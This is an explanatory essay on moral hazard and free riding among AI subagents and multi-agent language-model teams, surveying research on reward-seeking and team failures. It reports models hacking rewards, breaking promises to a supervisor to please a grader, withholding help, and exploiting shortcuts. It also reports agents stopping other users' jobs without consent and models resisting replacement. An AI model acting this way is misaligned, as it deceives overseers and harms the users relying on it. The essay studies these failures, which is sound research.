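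An inner optimizer could have its own payoff, and that payoff could conflict with the network's. Moral hazard also requires that the part gain from holding back, and this condition is harder to meet. A network with a fixed structure does the same arithmetic whether or not a part is helpful, so the part can't save effort by idling. It would need some other private benefit. For example, a part whose payoff depended only on stairs would benefit from holding back on the rest of a house if that led to more stairs.

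The third condition also works differently than it does in a firm. An employer can change a worker's pay but usually has to take his preferences as given, whereas gradient descent changes the part itself. If withholding useful work raises the loss on training examples, the update weakens the weights responsible, whatever goal they serve. This protects strongly against slacking that shows up in training, but much less against slacking in situations that training never covers. Some researchers also conjecture that a sufficiently capable part could influence its own training.

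### Is reward what a trained system seeks?

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained with rewards need not want reward. If so, training with rewards does not by itself supply the payoff that the first condition requires. When a robot receives a reward for picking up trash, the training program strengthens whatever calculations led the robot to pick it up. The robot may come to recognize and seek out trash without representing the reward. Turner predicted that deep reinforcement learning agents would not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

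Critics replied that a system with a good understanding of the world will score higher by choosing actions it expects the training process to reward than by just trying to do the task, so training should favor the first strategy. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

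In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner has since conceded that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude toward rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

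Cheating on tests is much more common. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces results from the evaluation group METR, in which reward hacking occurred 80 percent of the time under the original instructions, 70 percent with an instruction not to do it, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Turner argues that such cheating shows models finding unintended solutions, not pursuing the reward signal. One reader responded that models like OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Another doubted that the distinction matters much in practice, since a model in use may have no reward signal to overwrite.

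### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The cheating rates can't settle the dispute because models with different aims can cheat in the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested motives more directly. They trained copies of a model on invented documents about what its developers want and what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

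The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| | Believed the grader rewards task completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested the model on harmless choices of programming style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model followed the grader's preference more as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

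This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, and it counts against a strong reading of Turner's 2022 prediction. It doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because the method can't distinguish that from seeking the grader's approval as a means to something else. The trend also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In a separate comparison, two models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests were more sensitive to the grader than the original models, but by very different amounts. On one choice of programming style, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

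These experiments are poor evidence of free riding among a model's parts, because the conflict in them is between the whole model and its developers. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it was not holding back effort either.

Research on models' internal activity gives more direct evidence about the parts. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of graders, and that steering the model against it changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore affects what the model does, but a component can do that without having goals, as a thermostat does in a heating system. To call the representation a subagent, researchers would need evidence that it pursues a payoff of its own, and to find moral hazard, they would also need to show that it gains by contributing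 less.

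## Language-model agents as team members

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending a message, and receives the results. Systems of several such agents are the clearest artificial case of the teams that economists study. A prompt can give each agent its own payoff, which the model can read and act on. Checking another agent's work takes tokens and time but mostly benefits that agent, and the rest of the team may never learn whether anyone did it.

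*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) borrows an economic model in which a principal delegates work to an agent who has private information and may have different aims. The paper points out that a supervising model can't see everything its subordinates have read, can't easily interpret their parameters, and may see little of their reasoning. It also cites experiments in which models misbehaved when facing replacement. Its example of moral hazard is a gold miner who shirks under a fixed wage but works hard if he gets a bonus for finding gold.

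The bonus works because the miner wants money and dislikes digging. The case for hidden information among language-model agents is strong, but a model that resists replacement doesn't necessarily dislike work. Experiments are needed to find out whether these agents hold back effort to avoid something they dislike.

### A favor with a price

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game around Holmström's problem. The agents form a ring, and each has a case with several options. An agent can see how much each of its options is worth, but not which one is unsafe. Only the agent before it in the ring can find that out. The game has four stages:

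1. Each agent reads its own case and a question that it can answer for a reward.
2. Each agent either answers the question or pays a query cost, k, to learn which option in the next agent's case is unsafe.
3. An agent that has queried can post an anonymous warning on a public board.
4. Each agent reads the board and chooses an option in its own case.

The team succeeds only if every agent chooses its best safe option.

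To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted one of two agents so that the team would succeed if the other agent queried and fail if it didn't. The agent under test earned 0.35 for answering its question, 0.15 for a correct final choice, which the script guaranteed, and a share α of the team's success, which was worth 1 in all. Its payoff was therefore 0.15 + α − k if it queried and 0.15 + 0.35 if it didn't, so querying paid only if

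α > 0.35 + k.

With a query cost of 0.10, the boundary is 0.45. An agent with a share of 0.40 loses 0.05 by helping, even though its help costs only 0.45 in total and makes the team's success possible.

Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models at nine query costs. Three models switched close to the predicted boundary. The table shows how often they helped when helping changed their own payoff slightly, and how far their switching points were from the boundary on average.

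| | Helping loses 0.05 | Helping breaks even | Helping gains 0.05 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% | 0.024 |

The other two, Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, helped more than half the time at every setting. When helping lowered their own payoff, Fable helped in 97.9 percent of cases and Opus in 46.3 percent. Both understood the payoffs, answering every test question about them correctly. In their written explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Opus helped in only 15 percent of cases where the loss was 0.05, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger, which it would not do if it were calculating its own payoff.

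### The same models without a script

When both agents choose freely, each gains from helping only if the other helps too. With a query cost of 0.10 and equal shares, an agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to query, and also for neither to query. A selfish agent should query only if it thinks its partner is at least 90 percent likely to do so. Even an agent that cared equally about both payoffs would need to believe the chance was above 30 percent, because a lone query lowers the pair's total payoff.

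Sol queried every time in this game, and its teams always succeeded. Opus queried 90 percent of the time, and its teams succeeded in 78 percent of episodes. Fable had helped a scripted partner almost regardless of its own payoff, but here it queried only 27 percent of the time, and its teams never succeeded. Doubts about its partner could explain why it queried so rarely. But Fable also passed on useful information in only 2 percent of opportunities. Posting a warning was free, so neither selfishness nor caution explains why it paid for facts and then failed to share them. Much of its failure looks like error, since it also met the game's format requirements only 49 percent of the time.

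Sol's behavior differed in the opposite direction. With equal shares, helping stops being an equilibrium once the query cost exceeds 0.15, although both agents are still better off if both help, as long as the cost is below 0.30. Sol still queried 70 percent of the time at a cost of 0.30, and 4 percent at 0.40. It followed its own payoff when its partner was scripted, but came closer to doing what was best for the pair when its partner was a copy of Sol, perhaps because it expected the copy to make the same choice.

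### A shortcut that replaced helping

Malenfant next used GEPA, a method in which a model rewrites its instructions after reviewing its own transcripts and scores. With Muse Spark, team success rose from 22.2 percent to 100 percent while querying fell from 51.1 percent to 0.3 percent, so the agents were succeeding without helping one another.

The program that generated the cases always made the most valuable option the unsafe one. No prompt mentioned this, but the optimizer could discover it from the scores. All three of Muse's optimized prompts told the agents to avoid the most valuable option and take the next best. Malenfant then kept these prompts fixed and changed which option was unsafe. Team success fell to 12.5 percent when the unsafe option no longer depended on value, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the least valuable one. With Muse's original prompt, the team succeeded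 89 and 100 percent of the time in these two versions, respectively.

Opus also reached 100 percent with each of three optimized prompts. One prompt told the agents to query and kept working when the regularity changed. The other two relied on the shortcut and failed just as Muse's did. An operator who looked only at team success during optimization could not have distinguished these prompts.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, rewards a query according to the difference it makes. For each set of two cases, it creates four versions that read identically but hide different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible text can succeed in all of them. It runs each version both with the agent querying and with the agent answering its own question, then subtracts the best score without a query from the score with one. The credit is the smallest of the four differences, or zero if that is negative.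 This is a form of difference reward, and replaying both choices avoids inferring credit from a single record of text. GEPA still proposes the new prompts, but CREDIT determines which to keep.

With CREDIT, both Muse and Opus queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. A small open model, OLMo-7B, reached 42 percent team success in the original version, compared with 3 percent under GEPA alone. But the trained agents kept querying even when they didn't need to. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, an agent could take the most valuable option without asking, and none of Opus's queries improved the result. CREDIT preserved the habit of helping, which is useful if the operator expects conditions to change, but the agents didn't learn when help was needed.

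### Teams in which nobody checks

Most working teams of agents lack the explicit payoffs of the agents in Malenfant's game, but they can still leave important work undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this scenario if missed. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

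Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

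Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced this gap to 4 points, so these behaviors accounted statistically for 84 percent of it. The evidence is weaker for the news recommender, where the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In addition, the Claude model that labeled the behaviors saw each run's final result first, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely on quotations from the transcripts.

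The experiments with remedies are more convincing because the researchers changed the team and measured the effect. The most useful single change to the sepsis teams was having the manager name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to edit any file. This raised the score by 26 points on average. Adding a document in which the manager set out safety requirements increased the gain to 32 points. The document alone added 15 points without making agents test more often, apparently by making each coder more cautious. Neither having agents review one another's work nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped some models, but only partly.

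The coders had no payoff to protect and did not pay for their tests, so Holmström's moral hazard problem does not apply. The safety lead monitored even though, unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, it had no residual claim. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to an assigned module can be sensible obedience, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also do damage. The team's failure arose because no agent's instructions covered the whole program.

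### Agents that serve different people

Agents may also share resources while working for different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent against a single coordinator that served everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a token budget, programmers sharing a queue for merging code, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups sharing an order or booking. The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings, where team members could communicate. Scores are percentages of the best achievable value, except for the clinic, where they are the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without another patient losing out.

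| | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as teams did.

In the token-budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This resembles the fall in effort when more partners split an output equally, but here the agents had an incentive to act. An agent that did nothing left its own user's jobs undone, and a selfish agent would have rushed to claim the shared tokens before the others did. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank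 other users' jobs without consent several times per episode, and those episodes usually had higher total scores.

The remedies also suggest that the causes varied. With a token budget, adding a lead agent to direct the others helped at every team size. In the merge queue, telling the agents which changes mattered most could work as well as adding a lead. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator.

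Having a lead made no difference to shared orders and bookings, where the problem was unread messages. The user's request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of episodes, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Bonuses would not have shown the agent its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the agents honored the request in 73 percent of episodes, compared with 46 percent in a rerun without the rule.

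### How large a team, and how strong a reward?

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how a designer should choose both the size of a team and the strength of its rewards. Each agent receives a fixed sum plus b times a measure of the team's total effort. The measure contains random error with variance G(n)σ², where n is the number of agents and G grows faster than n. If a unit of effort is worth q, effort e costs an agent ce²/2, and r is its aversion to risk, the best bonus rate is

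b = q/(1 + rcG(n)σ²).

When the measure becomes noisier, the designer can weaken the bonus or shrink the team. Suppose G(n) is n² and rcσ² is 0.01. The best team then has ten agents and a bonus rate of q/2. If the variance quadruples and the team stays at ten, the best rate falls to q/5. But the designer does better to cut the team to five and keep the rate at q/2. Ray proves that the best rate stays constant only when G is a power of n. In other cases it falls, but by less than it would in a team of fixed size.

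Ray also adds a supervising agent that can pay to make the measure more accurate. The supervisor's pay depends on the same measure, so it monitors to reduce its own risk.

These results depend on agents disliking risk. If r is zero, the best rate is always q, noise doesn't matter, and the supervisor has no reason to monitor. Ray suggests that a run of low payments could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down, which would give it a reason to avoid risk. That might apply to agents that buy their own computing, but not to the coders in the sepsis experiment, because they received no pay. The workers in the model are also assumed to be identical, except in a later part where their quality varies and the best supervisors should oversee the best workers.

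### Which agent caused the failure?

When a team of agents fails, its operator wants to know which agent to change. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, provided later steps adjusted to the correction. If there are several such errors, the paper attributes the failure to the earliest. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts needed 84 hours in total to label them and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the exact step in only 14.2 percent.

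*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does better by first mapping which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one failure, a web agent correctly retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent left out one film when comparing two lists, and a later step reported five shared films instead of six. The method used the map to trace the error to the comparison. On Who&When, it identified the agent responsible in up to 72.3 percent of cases and the step responsible in up to 52.7 percent. The same model reading the whole log at once found the step in only 17.9 percent, so most of the gain came from the method rather than from a newer model.

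On part of a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, accuracy reaches 85.4 percent for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 80.3 percent for identifying the step. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the dataset's creators produced 12,326 failures by inserting an error into successful runs. This makes the labels more reliable but may make the errors easier to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each benchmark it examined, including Who&When Pro, a predictor that never compared steps could match or beat GPT-4.1, an older language model.

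Greater accuracy would not resolve some disagreements about blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single failure can have several valid explanations that name different agents. The same problem arises in dividing the output in version B, where each member could claim all of it. Blaming the earliest error settles the matter only by convention, and the convention suits omissions particularly badly. If nobody on a team of nine tests a program, any of them could have prevented the failure, and blaming the member who had the earliest chance to do so may just mean blaming whoever acted first.

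*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times to measure how much it changes the chance of success, and uses Shapley values when steps interact. Operators can then compare the effects of several steps instead of attributing a failure to only one.

### Shirking, imitation or error

The best evidence of shirking is that Sol and Nemotron stopped helping almost exactly where helping stopped increasing their own payoff. But Malenfant's prompts supplied the payoffs, so these models may have been following instructions rather than a preference of their own. The distinction may not matter much to an operator, because an agent prompted to maximize a private payoff may do so even when this hurts the team.

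Other failures resemble those of human teams, perhaps because models learn from human writing. Srinivasan and colleagues compare their coders to the bystanders in psychology experiments who fail to help when others are present. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to make a choice. The facts everyone knew favored the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85 percent of the time. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. This resemblance suggests imitation but doesn't prove it, since any group that fails to pool its information would make the same mistake.

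Teams of agents also make some errors that human teams would be less likely to make. When Anthropic set 30 copies of a model to work on a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests over different services. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two models, the overall rate at which agents chose each service barely changed. The agents had left capacity unused because they reasoned alike from the same information, so a larger share of the team's reward would not have helped them.

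The results so far give little basis for predicting how the newer models now in use will behave. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news recommender. Researchers could test for shirking more directly by charging the sepsis coders different amounts for running tests. If the coders neglected testing just as often when it was free as when it was expensive, private cost would not explain the neglect.

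## Whether subagents can contract over output they cannot attribute

Somebody writes the terms under which a team of language-model agents works. Subagents inside a single mind or program may have nobody to do this, so they would have to agree on terms themselves. Some writers on agency argue that they would, and that subagents with different preferences would bargain until they behaved like one coherent agent. If the subagents' disagreements waste something they all value, some deal would leave each of them better off. If bargaining takes no time or resources and agreements hold, they will keep making such deals until there is no deal left that would benefit them all.

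Holmström's theorem is a problem for this argument. Both members of version A would be better off if each supplied 1 unit of effort instead of ½. They can talk for as long as they like and enforce any agreement about how to divide the output, but they still can't reach that result this way, because neither can see who kept the bargain.

### The bargaining argument

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that a committee whose members can veto changes wastes nothing, even though no single ranking describes its choices. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members of such a committee would sign contracts that give it a single ranking.

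In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to swap it for one with another topping. They swap only if both of them want to. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each agrees to give up his veto, and they then get anchovy instead of mushroom on 10 percent of evenings and pepperoni instead of anchovy on another 10 percent. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom on 10 percent of evenings, so each gains 0.1 on average. If one kind of swap would happen more often than the other, they can make the contract partly random to keep the frequencies equal.

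Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a breakdown in bargaining would stop a group from closing gaps like this in its preferences. They acknowledge some unresolved problems, including that members who disagree about which offers are likely may not find a contract that appeals to both. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) rejects a more basic claim in the argument, that an agent with such gaps will follow a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. If that objection is right, subagents could avoid waste without adopting a single ranking, and they would have less reason to sign a contract.

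*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) describes an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain over how the agent will change. A simple subagent might keep its influence as others become more intelligent because it secured that influence early. Ngo asks what would make such bargains binding without an outside enforcer, since later versions of the agent may find the promises of earlier ones burdensome and misguided. He tentatively answers that self-trust would, because someone who breaks his past self's commitments has little reason to expect his future self to keep his current ones.

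Ngo is therefore aware that enforcement is a problem, but neither account includes work that the other subagents can't see. John and David can see every offer and every veto, and neither of them has to make the pizza. If they had to bake it together and could judge only the result, a contract requiring both to work hard would be difficult to enforce.

### Coherent but inefficient

Hidden effort wouldn't necessarily make a group look incoherent. When the members of version A split output equally, each chooses an effort of ½. A single agent would choose the same efforts if it maximized

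(a₁ + a₂)/2 − a₁²/2 − a₂²/2.

This agent bears both costs in full but values output at half its worth. Its behavior is consistent, and an observer might think it was a bit lazy. But both subagents would prefer that each exert an effort of 1.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), a group is, roughly, a collective agent if treating it as a single agent with a goal correctly predicts what it will do, including when circumstances change. The pair in version A seems to meet this definition, but the pair in version B might not, because it can get stuck at zero effort, which no single agent with the corresponding goal would choose.

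The bargaining argument therefore conflates two conclusions: that subagents will come to act as one agent, and that they will secure every gain they all want. The first can be true without the second, so coherent behavior in a person or program is not evidence that its parts have solved their incentive problem.

### How well the premises fit a single mind

In Holmström's model, team members give something up when they contribute. The same is true of a subagent if attention or computing time is scarce, because contributing to a joint task leaves it with less for goals the others don't share. The term a²/2 can then stand for the value of what it gives up. This is plausible for subagents with different goals that each control part of a limited resource, but much less plausible for a component that would otherwise sit idle.

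*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models the brain as an organization in which systems responsible for different tasks compete for limited resources, such as the glucose and oxygen that neurons need to fire. Each system's objective is to do its own task as well as possible, and it keeps working as long as it has resources and the task is unfinished. Such a system might request too many resources, but it has no incentive to shirk.

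Alonso and colleagues also give reasons why parts of a brain may lack information about one another. Neurons that detect something have that information before others do, and some regions are connected directly in only one direction or not at all. In the model, the missing information is how much each system needs. These limits are weaker evidence that a system's effort could be hidden, because a system that uses up resources sends a signal that brings it more.

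Parts of a program may be able to read one another's memory exactly, which makes hidden effort less likely. But a part reading a list of numbers may not be able to tell whether another part searched thoroughly for a good plan or stopped at the first passable one. To find out, it might have to repeat the search, much as a monitor who wanted to direct a lawyer would have to prepare the case himself.

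Subagents that can see one another's effort still need an agreement that can depend on it. In a program, the agreement can itself be code, which can refer to any record the program keeps. Such subagents could reward one another for computing time used or options examined, so Holmström's theorem would not apply to them. They would then face the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, because computing time is easier to record than careful thinking. It is much less clear what would serve as a contract in a human mind. If people strengthen or drop habits based on overall outcomes, their internal bargains may depend on the joint result by default.

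The premise that the members work together only once fits a person worst. Any subagents in a human mind would deal with one another many times a day for decades, long enough for repetition to sustain effort. But luck affects most of what people do, and it makes repetition less effective when results don't show who slackened. A program may also run only once and stop at a time that all its parts can foresee.

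Self-trust in Ngo's sense resembles cooperation through repetition and needs similar information. Suppose someone resolves to concentrate all afternoon and gets little done. If he can't tell whether he broke the resolution or the work was unusually hard, he can't tell whether his earlier self was trustworthy.

### Conflict over goals

Subagents can also disagree about things they can all observe. Suppose one wants to spend a free day painting and another wants to spend it running, and both can see how the time is spent. Better measurement would not help them agree, because neither is hiding anything.

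Lee and colleagues' model contains only conflicts of this kind, since each subagent's preferences are known and none of them has to work. Even so, they prove that some sets of subagents can't form a coalition that makes every member better off, whatever weight each one receives. They also show that whether every member can benefit depends on how the group combines its members' probability distributions. An ordinary weighted average, unlike a geometric one, can never benefit one subagent without harming another. Using an ordinary average amounts to choosing one subagent at random to decide for everyone, which can be very bad for subagents that disagree with the one chosen.

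Jørgensen and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens disagreed about how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When each country followed its median voter, the prediction error was 89 percent smaller than if they had assumed that nothing would change. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the error was 9 percent larger than if they had assumed no change. People with conflicting goals can therefore act much like a single agent if they have a suitable way of making decisions.

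Conflict between subagents can lead to moral hazard when one of them controls something the others can't see. If two subagents agree to paint, the one that would rather be running might let its attention drift. The other would see only a poor painting, which could also be due to a lack of talent.

### When the subagents want the same thing

Giving subagents a common goal removes the conflict but doesn't always remove the temptation to free ride. Suppose both subagents can enjoy the output of version A in full, as they could a tidy house. They don't have to divide it, just as learning units don't have to divide a reward signal that a program copies to each of them. Each subagent's payoff is then a₁ + a₂ minus the cost of its own effort. Each gets a benefit of 1 from an extra unit of its own effort, so each chooses an effort of 1.

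Whether this is efficient depends on how we count the benefit.

| Efforts | Output | Each subagent's payoff | Surplus if output counts once | Surplus if both subagents' enjoyment counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 |

If output counts once, the efficient effort is 1 each. If both subagents' enjoyment counts, an extra unit of output is worth 2, and the efficient effort is 2 each. Both subagents would prefer this to efforts of 1 each, but either could then raise its own payoff from 2 to 2.5 by cutting its effort to 1. For any number of subagents, the proportional loss is the same as under an equal split of ordinary output.

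The owner of a cleaning program who bears the cost of its computing would count the tidy house once and be satisfied with efforts of 1. The subagents, judging by their own payoffs, would see that they could gain by raising their efforts to 2. Giving each of them a weight of ½ leaves the efficient effort at 2, because it halves the costs as well as the enjoyment.

It is hard to say which way of counting is right for a person. A single subagent that controlled both efforts and bore both costs would choose efforts of 1 and 1, which would be efficient. If we describe the same person as two subagents that each bear one of the costs, the efficient effort doubles, although nothing about the house or the work has changed. Splitting a subagent doesn't change the geometric average that Lee and colleagues use, because two identical subagents with weights of 0.2 have the same effect as one with a weight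 of 0.4, but their model has no private costs to divide. Unlike a theory of shirking in a firm, where we can count the employees, a theory of shirking inside a mind has to include a reason for assuming two subagents rather than one.

Subagents with the same goal can also fail to coordinate, even if effort is no burden to them. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If each responds only to the other's current choice, they can get stuck at 0, whereas a single agent would have chosen 1 for both. They behave as one agent if each assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt.

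Communication would solve this problem, because an agent that hears its partner plans to choose 1 has good reason to choose 1 too. It would not solve the tidy-house problem if both subagents' enjoyment counts, because a subagent could promise an effort of 2 and still gain by supplying 1.

### Who could monitor, and who could take the loss?

The coordinator in Alonso and colleagues' model is the most developed candidate for an internal manager. It tries to maximize the combined performance of all the tasks without knowing how much some of the systems need. The best it can do is guarantee each system a minimum and let a system take more only if another leaves part of its share unused. Suppose there are ten units and two systems, each guaranteed five. If they need three and eight, the first takes three and the second takes seven. Neither gains by exaggerating its need, since the first has no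 use for a fourth unit and the second already gets everything left.

This rule needs no contract or detailed reports. The coordinator supplies resources gradually, monitors whether each system uses them up, and decides whether to send more. The model also predicts that a task's share of resources will depend partly on how much it needed in the past. Alonso and colleagues report that this matches experiments, and that in their model it happens only if needs are hidden. The match is only indirect evidence of private information in the brain, since some other mechanism could produce the same dependence on past needs, and it is not evidence of shirking.

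Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, describe an internal manager that looks more like an employer. Their model has two systems, one of which lacks information that the other has. The uninformed system allows more consumption only in return for more labor, as when someone lets himself watch a film after finishing his tax return. This rule works only if the uninformed system knows how much labor took place.

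A monitor doesn't always need a claim on the residual. Jørgensen and colleagues study a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the action that the critic rates most highly, and the critic is scored on how accurately it predicts the reward. Neither part's objective is to maximize the reward, but the researchers prove that in a simple one-step case the two together behave like one agent that maximizes it. The proof assumes that the critic always makes the best possible prediction, so it doesn't cover a critic for which accuracy takes effort.

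A subagent could also report to someone outside the agent. Ngo suggests that a subagent whose goals match those of humans might gain influence over an AI system because it could warn people about the other subagents, even if it never did. The same threat would also help deter shirking, provided the subagent could see what the others were doing and people could believe its reports.

A budget breaker, an outsider who takes what the members forfeit, is harder to find. If an agent consists entirely of its subagents, the agent as a whole can't play this role, because anything it keeps still belongs to them. A person might deny himself a treat after a bad day's work, but every subagent that wanted the treat would then favor letting him have it anyway. Saving the treat for later doesn't help much if the same subagents will share it.

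A program's operator is a more plausible budget breaker. She can take back unused computing time after a poor result, and the subagents can't outvote her. Eswaran and Kotwal's objection to budget breakers is weaker here, since an operator who wants the output has little reason to sabotage it to save computing time. She is also the obvious residual claimant, since she keeps the value of the work after paying for the computing. But she could often do without a group penalty by inspecting or retraining the subagents.

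Subagents could also avoid joint output where possible. Ngo worries that a coalition will become dysfunctional if many subagents weigh in on every decision, and he suggests clear boundaries between their responsibilities. Such boundaries would also make it easier to trace results to individual subagents, as separate baskets do for apple pickers. Subagents would lose the most by separating their work where they accomplish much more together than apart.

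### Are there any subagents?

Some critics object that Wentworth's committees only represent a pattern of choices and may not describe real minds. Someone might refuse to trade mushroom for pepperoni because he lacks information or doesn't want to think about it, and we could still describe him as a committee. But the members of that committee would be imaginary and have no effort to withhold, so they couldn't shirk.

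This objection is right about the mathematics. To apply Holmström's theorem, we need evidence of parts that have their own preferences and control an input they would rather not supply. The models of the brain don't provide that evidence. Alonso and colleagues define a system by the task it performs, and say that two systems need not be physically separate areas. Their coordinator isn't an organ either, and researchers are still studying the regions that may do its job. The models treat these systems as agents to derive predictions, which could be correct even if the systems have no preferences.

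Some capable agents have no subagents, such as a simple chess program that searches through moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. Supporters of the coalitional view can reply that more general agents have to combine specialized ways of thinking, and that limited communication makes it inefficient to merge them all. This is a good argument for specialized parts, but a part can be specialized without having preferences, as a kidney is. Supporters also acknowledge that their theory is incomplete. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that researchers still lack a good mathematical account of agents made up of other agents.

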